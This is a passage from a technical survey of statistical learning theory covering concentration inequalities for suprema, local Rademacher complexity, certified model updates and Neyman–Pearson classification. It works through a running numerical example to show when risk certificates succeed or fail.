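Scenario problems also show that VC dimension and compression are far from a complete theory. In *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms*, Berger and Jungers (2025) ask which algorithms are "probably approximately correct", meaning that for any risk limit and any failure probability, some finite number of samples is enough to meet both, whatever the distribution. For algorithms that satisfy all the sampled constraints, either a finite VC dimension or a compression scheme of fixed size guarantees this. Berger and Jungers construct a convex problem in the plane whose possible solutions have infinite VC dimension, so VC bounds give no guarantee. But because the problem has only two variables, the convex theory still guarantees a low risk with a modest number of samples.

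Berger and Jungers also give an example where compression fails but the VC bound still applies. Each constraint forbids one whole number, and the algorithm returns one plus the sum of all the forbidden numbers in the sample. This answer is larger than every forbidden number, so it satisfies all the sampled constraints. No small subset of the sample determines it, because every sampled constraint contributes to the sum and the number of possible sums soon exceeds the number of small subsets. The VC dimension is only 1, since each answer violates exactly one possible constraint. Berger and Jungers also define the dVC dimension, which must be finite for any algorithm with the property, but they show that a finite value does not guarantee the property.

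In a follow-up, *The Internal Growth Function*, Berger and Jungers (2026) adapt the growth function to scenario problems and obtain finite sample sizes for a strictly larger set of problems than earlier conditions covered. Their criterion is sufficient for an algorithm to be probably approximately correct, and it is also necessary if the algorithm is monotone and stable. "Stable" here, unlike above, means that adding a constraint the current decision already satisfies leaves the decision unchanged. This holds, for example, when the algorithm picks the unique decision that minimizes the objective among those satisfying the sample.

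## Bringing variance into the bound on the worst error (1996–2006)

In the running example, McDiarmid's inequality adds 0.0122 to the expected worst gap, E[G], so a rule with a measured loss of 4% fails even if E[G] is zero. Much of this margin is unnecessary, because the inequality uses the maximum change in G from replacing one case, 1/n, for every rule. For a rule that errs on 4% of cases, replacing a case changes the measured loss only if the rule errs on exactly one of the old and new cases, which happens less than 8% of the time.

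Bennett's inequality avoids this waste for a single fixed rule by using the variance. A Bennett-type inequality for whole classes of rules has existed since 1996, but textbooks such as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) still derive their basic guarantee from McDiarmid's inequality and symmetrization.

### Talagrand's inequality and its constants

Michel Talagrand proved that inequality in 1996. Massart (2000), in *About the Constants in Talagrand's Concentration Inequalities for Empirical Processes*, states it for a supremum of sums such as Z = nG. Each case contributes to a rule's sum the rule's risk minus its loss on that case, which has expected value 0. If no contribution is larger than b in size, then

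P(Z ≥ E[Z] + t) ≤ K exp( −(t/(K′b)) ln(1 + tb/W) ),

where W is the expected value of the largest sum of squared contributions in the class, and K and K′ are universal constants. With one rule in the class, W is n times the variance, and the inequality has the same form as Bennett's.

Nobody could compute a certificate from this, because Talagrand's intricate proof did not lead to attractive values for K and K′. Michel Ledoux soon found a much simpler proof, but one of its constants was 42 where Bernstein's inequality has 1. Massart refined Ledoux's argument and showed that, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ˣ,

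Z ≤ (1 + ε) E[Z] + √(8nVx) + (2.5 + 32/ε) bx

for any ε > 0 fixed in advance, where V is now the largest variance of any rule's loss. Massart conjectured that the 8 could be a 2, as in the inequality for a single rule. Rio (2002), in *Une inégalité de Bennett pour les maxima de processus empiriques*, confirmed this for cases drawn from one distribution. Bousquet (2002), in *A Bennett concentration inequality and its application to suprema of empirical processes*, then brought the remaining constant down to its value in Bennett's inequality. Divided by n, Bousquet's bound is

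G ≤ E[G] + √( 2x(V + 2bE[G]) / n ) + bx/(3n),

with probability at least 1 − e⁻ˣ, so x = ln(1/δ).

The first term, E[G], is the same as in McDiarmid's inequality. The other two are the variance term and the range term. When the class has only one rule, E[G] is 0 and these two terms are exactly Bennett's. The extra 2bE[G] in the variance term accounts for the sample picking out the rule with the largest gap. That rule's squared contributions on the sample may add up to more than the expected total for any single rule, so Talagrand's W can exceed nV. Klein and Rio (2005) note in *Concentration Around the Mean for Maxima of Empirical Processes* that the excess is at most 16E[Z] when b is 1.

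For losses between 0 and 1, b = 1 is always safe. But Bousquet's theorem requires only an upper limit on the contributions, and a rule's risk minus its loss can't exceed its risk. So if every rule in the class has a risk of at most 10%, b can be 0.1.

Suppose this holds in the running case, so that V is at most 0.09, and suppose E[G] is 0.005, roughly what a dozen unrelated rules with that risk would give. With b = 1, the variance term is 0.0077 and the range term is 0.0001. The total slack is 0.0128, compared with 0.0172 from McDiarmid's inequality and about 0.034 from Massart's version with the best ε. A rule passes if its measured loss is below 3.7%, so the running case, at 4%, still fails. Setting b = 0.1 reduces the slack only to 0.0124, and even then E[G] would have to be about 0.0026 or less for the running case to pass.

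The next table shows how the pieces change with the sample size if E[G] shrinks like 1/√n, as it typically does for a fixed class.

| Cases, n | E[G] (assumed) | Variance term | Range term | Total slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.107 | 0.010 | 0.167 |
| 10,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0077 | 0.0001 | 0.0128 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00074 | 0.000001 | 0.00124 |

As the number of cases grows, the range term soon becomes negligible. The other two terms shrink at the same rate, so the variance term stays about one and a half times as large as E[G] in this small class. In a richer class, E[G] dominates. If E[G] were 0.03 at 10,000 cases, the variance term would be 0.0095, and E[G] would account for three quarters of the slack.

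No better concentration inequality can remove that part. Klein and Rio also bound how far the supremum can fall below its expected value. With E[G] = 0.03, their result implies that G exceeds 0.020 on at least 95% of samples, so a slack below 0.020 for the whole class would be wrong on those samples. Their inequalities also hold for independent cases from different distributions, such as fixed numbers of patients from several hospitals. This generality makes the range term four and a half times as large as Bousquet's, which adds less than 0.0004 here.

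### The entropy method

For the supremum, the mean of the exponential doesn't split into n factors as it does in Bennett's proof, because every case can affect which rule has the largest gap. Ledoux's entropy method replaces the product with an inequality for the entropy of a positive random variable Y, defined as E[Y ln Y] − E[Y] ln E[Y], which is zero if Y is constant. When Y depends on n independent cases, its entropy is at most a sum of n terms, one for each case. Each term is the expected entropy of Y when only that case varies and the others stay fixed.

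Bousquet applies this to Y = e^(λZ), scaling the problem so that b = 1. Let Zₖ be the supremum computed without case k. An inequality due to Massart bounds the entropy of Y by E[e^(λZ) Σₖ ψ(λ(Z − Zₖ))], where ψ(u) = e⁻ᵘ − 1 + u. For small u, ψ(u) is about u²/2, so each case's term in the sum is roughly proportional to the square of the amount that case adds to the supremum.

Each case adds at most 1. These amounts sum to at most Z, because the rule that attains the supremum on the full sample is also available when any one case is removed. The amount that case k adds is at least its contribution to the gap of the rule whose gap is largest without case k. That rule is fixed once the other cases are given, so the contribution of case k has expected value 0 and variance at most V. The largest variance of a single rule therefore enters the bound, even though the rule depends on the sample.

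The entropy of e^(λZ) equals λF′(λ) − F(λ) ln F(λ), where F(λ) = E[e^(λZ)], so these facts give a differential inequality for F. Its solution is

ln E[e^(λ(Z − E[Z]))] ≤ (nV + 2E[Z]) (e^λ − 1 − λ).

Apart from the added 2E[Z], this is what Bennett's argument gives for one rule, and Markov's inequality finishes the proof in the same way.

### Localization

Applying Bousquet's inequality to an entire class often gives no improvement over McDiarmid's. A typical class contains poor rules, and a rule that errs on half of all cases has a variance of 1/4. With V = 1/4 and E[G] = 0.005, the variance and range terms add up to 0.0126, slightly more than McDiarmid's 0.0122. In *Local Rademacher Complexities* (2005), Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson point out this weakness and apply the inequality to parts of the class instead. Vladimir Koltchinskii developed the same approach for general risk minimization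 in a 2006 paper.

A learner that selects for low measured loss is unlikely to choose a poor rule, so the richness of the set of poor rules should hardly matter. Local Rademacher complexity therefore takes the supremum only over rules whose variance is below some level r. Because these rules are unknown, Bartlett and colleagues assume that the variance of each rule's loss is at most a constant B times its risk, so that low-risk rules also have low variance. Losses between 0 and 1 always satisfy this with B = 1, because the square of such a loss never exceeds the loss itself.

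Let ψ(r) now be an upper bound on B times the expected Rademacher complexity of the rules at level r. The theory requires ψ to be a sub-root function, meaning it is nonnegative and never decreases, while ψ(r)/√r never increases. Unless it is zero everywhere, such a function satisfies ψ(r) = r at exactly one positive value, the fixed point r*. Take B = 1, so that r can stand for a level of risk. If a rule's risk is above r*, the typical estimation error is smaller than the risk, so much of the risk will appear on the sample. The error can be as large as the risk when the risk is below r*, and we then can't reliably distinguish the rule from a perfect one using the sample, so r* is roughly the smallest risk we can detect.

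For example, if ψ(r) = √(Ar), then r* = A. For a class of VC dimension d, A is proportional to d ln(n/d)/n. With d = 10 and a constant of proportionality of 1, A is 0.0069 in the running case. The complexity of the whole class, ψ(1), is √A = 0.083, twelve times larger. Apart from the logarithm, localization improves the rate from 1/√n for the complexity of the whole class to 1/n for the fixed point.

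The main theorem holds for any K > 1 chosen in advance. With probability at least 1 − e⁻ˣ, every rule in the class satisfies

R(f) ≤ (K/(K−1)) R̂(f) + 704Kr*/B + x(11w + 26BK)/n,

where w is the width of the interval that contains the losses.

The proof divides each rule's loss by a weight proportional to its variance, so that no reweighted loss has a variance above r, and then applies Bousquet's inequality. Bartlett and colleagues bound the complexity of the reweighted class by cutting it into slices. The variance level grows by a factor of 4 from each slice to the next, but the weights grow too, and the sub-root property keeps the sum over all slices below 5ψ(r)/B. Symmetrization doubles this bound, and replacing E[G] with Rademacher complexity in a convenient form multiplies it by another 1.1. The product of 5, 2 and 1.1 is 11, which the last step squares and multiplies by 4 to get 484.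 A cross term between complexity and chance fluctuation adds the other 220. The total of 704 comes from the method of proof, and there is no reason to think the problem requires such a large constant.

### Why the bound does not certify the running case

The bound multiplies the measured loss by K/(K−1), which exceeds 1. K must be greater than 5 to keep a measured loss of 4% below 5% after this multiplication, but a larger K makes the other terms larger. The best choice of K gives a slack of order √(R̂r*) + r*. The 1/n rate thus applies only to rules with a measured loss near 0, and at 4% the slack still shrinks like 1/√n.

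The constants are a bigger problem. With x = 3.00, B = 1 and w = 1, the bound for a measured loss of 4% is at least 8.6% for every K, even if r* is zero. With r* = 0.0069, the term 704r* alone is 4.9, so the bound is vacuous. If r* equals 10 ln(n/10)/n, certifying the rule would take about 210 million cases.

Bartlett and colleagues obtain much smaller constants by enlarging the class slightly. They add every rule's loss multiplied by each number between 0 and 1, and call the result the star-hull. Each high-variance rule then has a scaled-down version with variance at most r, so the proof no longer needs slices, and the constants 704 and 26 become 6 and 5. For a measured loss of 4%, the bound is then at least 6.0% when r* is zero. With the same formula for r*, certification would take about 1.3 million cases, against 245,000 for the relative-deviation bound. They acknowledge that their result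 for VC classes is similar to earlier ones, and value their method mainly because it also covers general real-valued functions.

### Fast rates for the excess risk

Localization achieves more when it bounds the excess risk over the best rule in the class, f*. It must then control the difference between a rule's loss and the loss of f* on the same case. If the variance of that difference is at most B times the excess risk, rules nearly as good as f* must make nearly the same errors as f*. Most of the estimation noise then cancels when a rule is compared with f*, and the rule with the lowest empirical risk has an excess risk at most of order r* plus a term in 1/n, even if f* has a high risk.

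This condition can fail, unlike the one on the losses themselves. It holds for squared loss when the class is convex and bounded. Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov showed that a more general form holds in classification if few cases have a label probability close to 1/2. If many do, two rules can disagree often and still have almost the same risk.

Fast rates for the excess risk can also help with a certificate. The best rule f* does not depend on the sample, so the inequality for one fixed rule bounds the gap between its true and measured risk. The local bound limits both how much worse the learned rule is than f* and how much better it can look on the sample. Together, these bounds show that the learned rule's risk is at most its measured loss, plus the slack for one fixed rule, plus terms of order r* and 1/n. Searching the class then adds only about 1/n, and the 1/√n part of the slack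 would be there without any search. In the running case, though, the slack for one fixed rule takes up about 0.005 of the available 0.01. The remainder is too small for the theorem's last term, which is at least 0.014 for differences of 0/1 losses, even with r* = 0.

*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (Farahmand, Precup and colleagues, 2014) uses local complexity to analyse policies that act over many steps. The algorithm estimates the value of each action under the current policy, trains a classifier to pick the better action, and repeats. Training weights each mistake by the difference in value between the actions. Localization gave a faster rate for the estimation error than earlier analyses, and the results cover policy classes of infinite VC dimension. A separate condition, modelled on the one for ambiguous labels, limits how often two actions have nearly equal values.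 These guarantees also concern excess risk rather than a fixed risk limit.

In *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition*, Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius remove the assumption that links the variance to the excess risk. They explain that this assumption often restricts the theory to convex classes and to learners that return a member of the class. Some problems, including the basic one of choosing among several models, involve a non-convex class and require a learner that can return a rule outside it, such as an average of the candidates.

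### Computing the fixed point from data

The fixed point depends on the unknown distribution, so a certificate has to use an estimate of the fixed point. Koltchinskii and Dmitry Panchenko proposed an iterative method for classes that contain a perfect rule. The method starts from the trivial risk bound of 1, computes the Rademacher complexity of the rules whose measured loss is within twice the current bound, and uses the result as the next bound. Each round has its own chance of error, so N rounds multiply the failure probability by about 2N.

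Bartlett and colleagues remove the need for a perfect rule. They replace ψ with a version that uses only the sample, and they show that its fixed point r̂* is, with high probability, at least as large as that of ψ. One probability statement then covers the whole calculation, however many rounds it takes. Repeated substitution, rₖ₊₁ = ψ(rₖ), converges quickly because each round replaces the ratio of the current value to the fixed point with its square root. Starting from 1, the calculation comes within 1% of a fixed point of 0.001 in ten rounds.

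For classification, each round requires a learner that minimizes a weighted count of errors on randomly altered labels, much as computing the global Rademacher complexity does. For kernel methods, which compare cases through a similarity function, the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between the sampled cases give a bound on r̂*. If these eigenvalues fall exponentially, the bound is of order (ln n)/n, but the theorem that converts it to a risk bound contains an unspecified constant.

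Computing the bound from data alone makes it much looser. The guarantee now fails with probability up to 3e⁻ˣ, so 95% confidence requires x = 4.09. The sample version of ψ multiplies the complexity by 20 and adds at least 13x/n, so r̂* is never below 0.0053 in the running case. For a measured loss of 4%, the resulting bound is above 15% even if the complexity is zero. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that r̂* is at most a constant times the true fixed point, which preserves the rate, but the constant, which they did not try to optimize, is 3,969 for losses between 0 and 1.

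*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) derives a local bound with explicit constants for a common way of fine-tuning large models, which trains only a low-rank change to a weight matrix. The paper bounds the local complexity by counting how many small balls cover the set of possible changes, then solves for the fixed point. The result is 1,728L²B² × (rank × matrix width)/n, multiplied by a logarithm, where L and B are constants of the loss. With L = B = 1, a rank of 8 and a width of 4,096, reaching 0.01 would require 5.7 billion cases, multiplied by the logarithm. The formula shows how the required sample grows with the rank, but it can't be used to certify a model fine-tuned on 10,000 cases.

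### Losses without an upper limit

All these inequalities need bounded losses, but some losses, such as a repair cost or a delay, have no natural maximum. Adamczak (2008), in *A tail inequality for suprema of unbounded empirical processes*, replaces the bound with a condition on the tails. For some α between 0 and 1, the probability that the largest contribution in the class exceeds t must fall at least as fast as exp(−(t/c)^α), up to a constant factor. Setting α = 1 allows exponential tails, and smaller values allow heavier ones.

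In Adamczak's theorem, the probability that the supremum exceeds (1 + η)E[Z] + t is at most

exp( −t²/(2(1+θ)nV) ) + 3 exp( −(t/(Cm))^α ),

where η and θ are small positive numbers that the user chooses and m measures the typical size of the largest contribution among all n cases and all rules. The first part is nearly the tail of a normal distribution with the variance of the worst single rule. The second allows for a few extreme cases. To prove it, Adamczak cuts off every contribution at eight times the expected maximum, applies Klein and Rio's inequality to what remains below the cutoff, and uses an older inequality of Talagrand's for the part above it. The constant C depends on α, η and θ, and the theorem does not give its value. A user who wanted a certificate would have to trace C through the proof and also know m, which the sample reveals poorly because it depends on rare events.

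If the loss has a finite variance σ² but may have heavy tails, the empirical risk becomes a poor estimate. Lerasle (2019), in *Selected topics on robust statistical learning theory*, explains that no guarantee for it can be essentially better than Chebyshev's inequality, even for one fixed rule. At a failure probability of 5%, Chebyshev's slack is 4.5σ/√n, compared with 2.4σ/√n for a normally distributed average. At 0.1%, the figures are 32σ/√n and 3.7σ/√n, so requiring high confidence makes the bound much looser.

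The median of means avoids much of this disadvantage. It divides the sample into blocks, averages the losses in each block, and takes the median of the averages, so one enormous loss can distort only one block's average. Lerasle shows that when only the variance is finite, such estimators behave almost as they would with normal data, up to a constant factor. The user still needs an upper limit on that variance, and the certificate adds its slack to the median instead of to the usual measured loss.

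### Certifying a small change to a model

Another kind of localization keeps the learner close to an existing model. In *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026), a developer with a fitted model draws fresh cases, called probes, to choose a small update. The developer computes an upper bound on the updated model's risk and accepts the update only if the bound is below a declared threshold. The bound covers all updates up to a fixed size, so the developer can use the same probes to choose the update's direction and to certify the result.

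The probes must not influence how the model is fitted. The paper gives an example of a model fitted using its probes, where a quantity measured as 0 on the probes has a true value of 1, regardless of the number of probes. The loss must also change smoothly with the model's parameters, which excludes 0/1 losses and threshold decisions, including the running case, unless the developer can bound them by a smooth loss. According to the paper, the bound may be too loose for any update to be accepted.

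*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm et al., 2025) also gives formal guarantees for updates. On benchmarks for continual learning and fine-tuning large pretrained models, its method preserved what a model had already learned at least as well as heuristic approaches did.

A long series of updates uses up data quickly, because *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* requires a fresh batch of probes for each step unless a separate argument justifies reuse. A developer with 10,000 cases and twenty planned updates would have 500 cases for each. Hoeffding's slack for a single fixed rule would then be 0.055, which is larger than the 5% limit. Allowing for the choice of update and for the twenty chances to be wrong would increase the slack further.

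## Training classifiers under a limit on their error rates (2002 onwards)

The bounds so far apply to whatever rule a learner has chosen. A developer who must meet a limit can also build it into training, by searching only among rules that appear to satisfy it on the sample. The simplest problem of this kind is Neyman–Pearson classification, named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who solved the corresponding problem for hypothesis tests in 1933. Every case belongs to class 0 or class 1, and mistakes on class 0 are more serious. A rule's type I error is its error rate on class 0, and its type II error is its error rate on class 1. The learner tries to minimize the type II error while keeping the type I error at or below α.

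Ordinary training minimizes the overall error rate, which can leave a high error rate on a rare class. Zhao, Feng and colleagues give an example in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015), using data from a German trial of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, with 56 high-risk and 190 low-risk patients. They trained classifiers on the gene expression of 164 patients, tested them on the other 82, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. A support vector machine labelled 60% of the high-risk patients as low-risk, penalized logistic regression 53%, and naive Bayes 31%. Their Neyman–Pearson method, with a 5% limit on this error, mislabelled 3.8%. But it labelled 76% of the low-risk patients as high-risk, compared with 10% for logistic regression.

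Only class 0 cases carry information about the type I error, so n in this section is the number of class 0 cases. The running example is now a rule that misclassifies 400 of 10,000 class 0 cases. If class 0 is the patients with a disease, a hospital with records of 10,000 patients, 1% of whom have the disease, has n = 100.

### Loosened constraints

Adam Cannon and colleagues began the theory of this problem in 2002, and Clayton Scott and Robert Nowak extended it in 2005. Their learner minimizes the measured type II error among rules whose measured type I error is at most α + ε/2, where α is the limit on the true type I error. Rigollet and Tong (2011) recount in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* that, with high probability, the learned rule then has a type II error close to that of the best rule that meets α and a type I error of at most α + ε, so the guarantee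 allows it to exceed the limit by up to ε.

The loosening protects the type II error. Let f* be the best rule with a true type I error of at most α. Its true type I error will often equal α exactly, in which case its measured type I error exceeds α on about half of all samples, and a learner that imposed α on the sample would discard it. With the extra ε/2, f* almost always satisfies the constraint, so the learned rule's measured type II error is no higher than that of f*, and a uniform bound extends the comparison to the true errors.

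For rules of VC dimension 10 in the running case, the VC inequality with the smaller constants requires ε/2 to be 0.095. The learner would accept rules with measured type I errors of up to 14.5%, and the guarantee would be only that the true error is at most 24%. To guarantee a true error of at most α, one could run the same procedure with α − ε as the target. The type II guarantee would then compare the learned rule with the best rule at the stricter limit, which may be much worse than f*. Cannon and colleagues already doubted that any bound on how much worse could hold for all distributions.

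If α is imposed on the measured error with no adjustment, the true error can exceed α. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, examines this for medical tests that compare a weighted sum of several biomarkers with a threshold. In simulations with three and six biomarkers, the weights and threshold maximized the measured specificity (the share of healthy people cleared) subject to a measured sensitivity (the share of ill people detected) of 95%. The true sensitivity was below 95% on average.

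Huang splits the error into two parts. Estimating the threshold adds a random error of order n^(−1/2), which is as likely to help as to hurt. Choosing the weights adds a smaller error of order n^(−2/3), which makes the measured sensitivity too high on average, another instance of the winner's curse. If both constants were 1, the two parts would be 1 and 0.2 percentage points in the running case. So removing the bias would bring the average to the limit, but the rule would still exceed the limit on roughly half of all samples.

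To correct the bias, Huang compares thresholds fitted on halves of the sample with cross-validated ones, which gives an estimate of the bias at half the sample size. Multiplying this estimate by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, scales it to the full sample. This correction meets the limit on average, and Huang develops a second one that meets it with a chosen probability. Both rest on asymptotic theory, so neither guarantees that the error rate stays within α at a given sample size.

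### Tightened constraints

Rigollet and Tong instead make the constraint on the sample stricter than the limit. Their learner searches over all weighted averages, or votes, of M base classifiers. Each base classifier returns a number between −1 and 1 whose sign gives the predicted class. The learner replaces the 0/1 loss with a convex surrogate φ, which is continuous, never decreases and equals 1 at zero. Since a class 0 case counts as an error when the vote is zero or positive, its surrogate loss is never smaller than its 0/1 loss.

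The learner accepts only votes whose measured surrogate type I error is at most α − κ/√n, where

κ = 4√2 · L · √( ln(2M/δ) )

and L is the steepest slope of φ. Rigollet and Tong prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted vote has a true type I error of at most α. This certifies α itself.

The proof bounds the largest gap between true and measured surrogate loss over all votes. After symmetrization, a contraction inequality removes φ and introduces a factor proportional to L. The remaining expression is linear in the weights, so its largest absolute value over all votes occurs at a single base classifier. It is therefore enough to bound the expression for the M base classifiers instead of the infinite set of votes, and a union bound over them gives the logarithm in κ.

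With M = 1,000, L = 1 and α = δ = 0.05, κ is 18.4. At 10,000 cases, the slack is 0.184, so the tightened constraint would require a measured loss below −13%, which is impossible. The limit on measured loss rises above zero only when n exceeds (κ/α)², or about 136,000 cases. The constraint would allow a measured surrogate loss of 4% only with 3.4 million cases.

Much of this comes from the generality of the proof. The hinge loss, φ(x) = max(0, 1 + x), is linear for votes between −1 and 1, so each vote's gap is the weighted average of its base classifiers' gaps. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound then give a slack of √(2 ln(M/δ)/n) without symmetrization. The table shows how many class 0 cases are required under each argument before the tightened constraint is above zero.

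| Base classifiers, M | General surrogate with L = 1 | Direct argument for the hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 136,000 | 7,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 224,000 | 13,400 |

The surrogate also makes the constraint stricter than the intended limit on the error rate, and more data cannot correct this. Suppose a base classifier always returns −1 or 1. Each of its errors on class 0 then has a hinge loss of 2, so an error rate of 4% becomes a surrogate loss of 8%, above the 5% limit. Other convex surrogates do no better, because convexity requires φ(−1) + φ(1) to be at least 2φ(0) = 2. The surrogate loss of such a classifier is therefore at least twice its error rate whenever that rate is below one half.

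Rigollet and Tong also list the exponential and logistic losses as possible surrogates. For votes between −1 and 1, these losses are at least 0.37 and 0.45, respectively, so no vote could meet a 5% limit on either loss, and the running case fails under this method.

### What a tighter limit costs

The certificate for type I error would also hold for the 0/1 loss, with a suitable slack. Rigollet and Tong use a surrogate because tightening the type I constraint can raise the type II error. They prove this with two classifiers on the interval from 0 to 1, where cases from both classes are spread evenly. The first classifier assigns every case to class 0, and the second assigns cases with x ≤ α to class 1 and the rest to class 0.

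The first classifier has a type I error of 0 and a type II error of 1. The second has a type I error of α and a type II error of 1 − α. Averaging them produces no new classifier, because the sign of the average always agrees with one of the two. A type I error limit of α permits the second classifier, but any lower limit permits only the first. Tightening the limit therefore raises the type II error by α, and this increase stays the same as the sample grows and the tightening shrinks towards zero.

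In this example, the loss is only five percentage points at α = 5%, because the input carries no information about the class. It would be much larger if all class 1 cases had x ≤ α. The second classifier would then classify them all correctly, and tightening the limit would raise the type II error from 0 to 100%.

The problem arises because the type I error jumps from 0 to α, with no rule in between. A convex surrogate removes the jump. Suppose some vote has a surrogate type I error of at most α − ν₀. Moving the weights of the best permitted vote a fraction ν/ν₀ of the way towards this vote lowers the surrogate type I error to α − ν or less, because the surrogate of an average is at most the average of the surrogates. Tightening the limit by ν therefore raises the surrogate type II error by at most φ(1)ν/ν₀, where φ(1) is the largest possible loss. Rigollet and Tong give a slightly weaker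 bound, φ(1)ν/(ν₀ − ν). Both bounds go to zero as ν does.

Randomizing between the two classifiers would also work. A rule that picks one by tossing a biased coin can have any type I error between 0 and α, and its type II error changes smoothly with the bias of the coin. Neyman and Pearson's theory already allowed such tests. Some users can't accept a randomized rule because it may treat two identical patients differently.

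The full guarantee covers both errors with probability at least 1 − 2δ. If the safest vote has a surrogate type I error of a₀ and there are n₁ cases from class 1, the learned vote's surrogate type II error exceeds the best achievable one by at most

4φ(1)κ / ((α − a₀)√n) + 2κ/√n₁,

provided n is at least (4κ/(α − a₀))². With the hinge loss, 1,000 base classifiers and a₀ = 0, this minimum is 2.2 million class 0 cases. At that size, the first term equals 2, the largest possible hinge loss, so the bound is vacuous. Bringing the first term down to 0.1 would take about 870 million cases. The result shows that a learner can insist on α and still approach the best surrogate type II error, but it gives no useful number for a sample of ordinary size.

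Rigollet and Tong apply the same method to decisions under sampled constraints. Unlike the scenario approach, their version allows some violations. It limits the average of a convex surrogate for violations, subtracting the same κ/√n from the limit, and certifies that the true violation probability is at most α. They also bound how much this tightening worsens the objective value.

### Setting only the threshold

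A developer who doesn't need a uniform bound over all votes can train a score by any method and set the threshold using class 0 cases held out of training. Xin Tong, Yang Feng and Jingyi Jessica Li published such a method in 2018, and Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020) restate it in *Neyman-Pearson classification*. The developer scores n held-out class 0 cases, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and assigns a new case to class 1 if its score is above the k-th.

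The type I error exceeds α only if the k-th score lies below the score that a share 1 − α of the class 0 population falls under. This requires at least k of the n sampled scores to fall below that point. Each does so with probability 1 − α if scores are continuous, so the chance of a false certificate is

v(k) = Σ from j = k to n of C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j).

The developer picks the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ. This certifies that the type I error is at most α, for any scoring method and any distribution. As with the one-parameter families of Bates and colleagues, α needs no extra slack, because a higher threshold never increases the type I error.

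With 10,000 class 0 cases and α = δ = 0.05, the threshold may misclassify up to 463 of them. The running case passes, and the developer could lower the threshold slightly to catch more of class 1. By contrast, no classifier can meet the tightened constraint for 1,000 base classifiers at this sample size.

The method needs a minimum number of cases because even the highest sampled score may be too low a threshold. All n scores fall below the threshold needed to meet the limit with probability (1 − α)^n. This probability must be at most δ, so n must be at least ln δ / ln(1 − α), which means at least 59 cases when α = δ = 0.05. Tong and colleagues give the example of a lung cancer dataset that has too few cases, with only 31 mesothelioma patients out of 181. Even if the developer used all 31 to set the threshold and none to train the score, they could have at most about 80% confidence of meeting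 a 5% limit.

For such small samples, Tong and colleagues assume that the features in both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix. They compute a threshold from the estimated means and covariances, and this method requires no minimum number of class 0 cases. The certificate for α therefore depends on the normal model, which can hardly be tested with data from only 31 patients when each has 12,533 features.

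A classifier with a certified type I error can still have a type II error well above the minimum. Zhao and colleagues require both a type I error of at most α and an excess type II error that shrinks at a known rate. The second requirement needs enough class 0 cases with scores just above the ideal threshold, so they assume a minimum density of such cases, which they call a detection condition. If no class 0 cases scored between, say, 0.70 and 0.80, every threshold in that range would have the same type I error, and it would be impossible to tell from class 0 data which was best. A threshold of 0.80 would then miss all the class 1 cases with scores in that range without lowering the type I error. The guarantee on the type I error holds without the detection condition.

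Some users need limits on both kinds of error, but often no threshold meets both. One solution is to let the rule leave difficult cases undecided. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) controls the error rates among the cases the rule decides and aims to decide as many as possible. Its calibration procedure certifies both limits jointly in finite samples, with no added ε. Someone must then handle the undecided cases in another way.

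### How quickly the type II error can improve

Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, determine how quickly the excess type II error can shrink for arbitrary distributions. They first suppose that the learner knows the distribution of class 0, which is a reasonable approximation when class 0 is the general population and class 1 is people with a rare disease. The learner can then compute every rule's type I error exactly, so it can meet α with certainty and needs no slack.

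The worst-case excess type II error depends on whether the function class has a property that Kalan and Kpotufe call three-points separation. A function class has this property if it contains two rules that both assign some case to class 0, and each rule also assigns to class 1 some case that the other does not. The learner may then have to compare two groups of cases and decide which contains more of class 1. For such function classes, with VC dimension d and n₁ sampled cases from class 1, the worst-case excess is of order √(d/n₁), up to logarithmic factors. Every function class of VC dimension 3 or more has the property.

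Score thresholds lack this property. Of any two thresholds, the lower one assigns to class 1 everything that the higher one does. The learner only needs to find out whether the additional cases include any from class 1, and one example is enough to show that they do, so the excess error is of order d/n₁ or less. If one permitted rule assigns to class 1 everything that the others do, the learner can choose it without looking at class 1 data, and the excess error is zero. Ordinary classification has no such easy classes of rules, because its worst-case rate is never faster than 1/√n once there are two rules to choose from.

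When class 0 is known only from a sample, Kalan and Kpotufe return to the loosened constraint, guaranteeing a type I error of at most α + ε, and obtain similar rates for the type II error. Their theorem requires ε to be at most α/d, where d is the VC dimension, which is 0.005 for α = 0.05 and d = 10. It also requires enough class 0 cases to estimate every rule's type I error to within ε/2, which would be about 2 million cases if the unspecified constant in the sample size were 1.

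Rigollet and Tong's two classifiers show how much depends on what is known about class 0. They form an easy class, because the second assigns to class 1 everything that the first does and more. A learner that knows the distribution of class 0 chooses the second classifier, because its type I error is exactly α. A learner with only a sample can still choose it by accepting a type I error of up to α + ε. But a learner that has to certify α from the sample must usually reject it, however much data it has.

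Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, consider a developer with few local cases and a larger set from elsewhere, such as another hospital. Both classes may look different there, so a rule that meets a 5% limit at the other hospital may break it locally. Their procedure first finds rules that do well on the local sample. It then finds the lowest limit, at or above α, that at least one of these rules meets on the outside data, and discards the rules that exceed it.

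The outside class 1 cases help choose among the remaining rules, but only if some rule does well on both sets of class 1 cases. If the outside data are uninformative, the chosen rule is about as good as one trained on the local data alone. The guaranteed limit on type I error is α + ε, where ε is of order 1/√n and n is the number of local class 0 cases. Informative outside data can bring the actual type I error closer to α.

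### Several constraints at once

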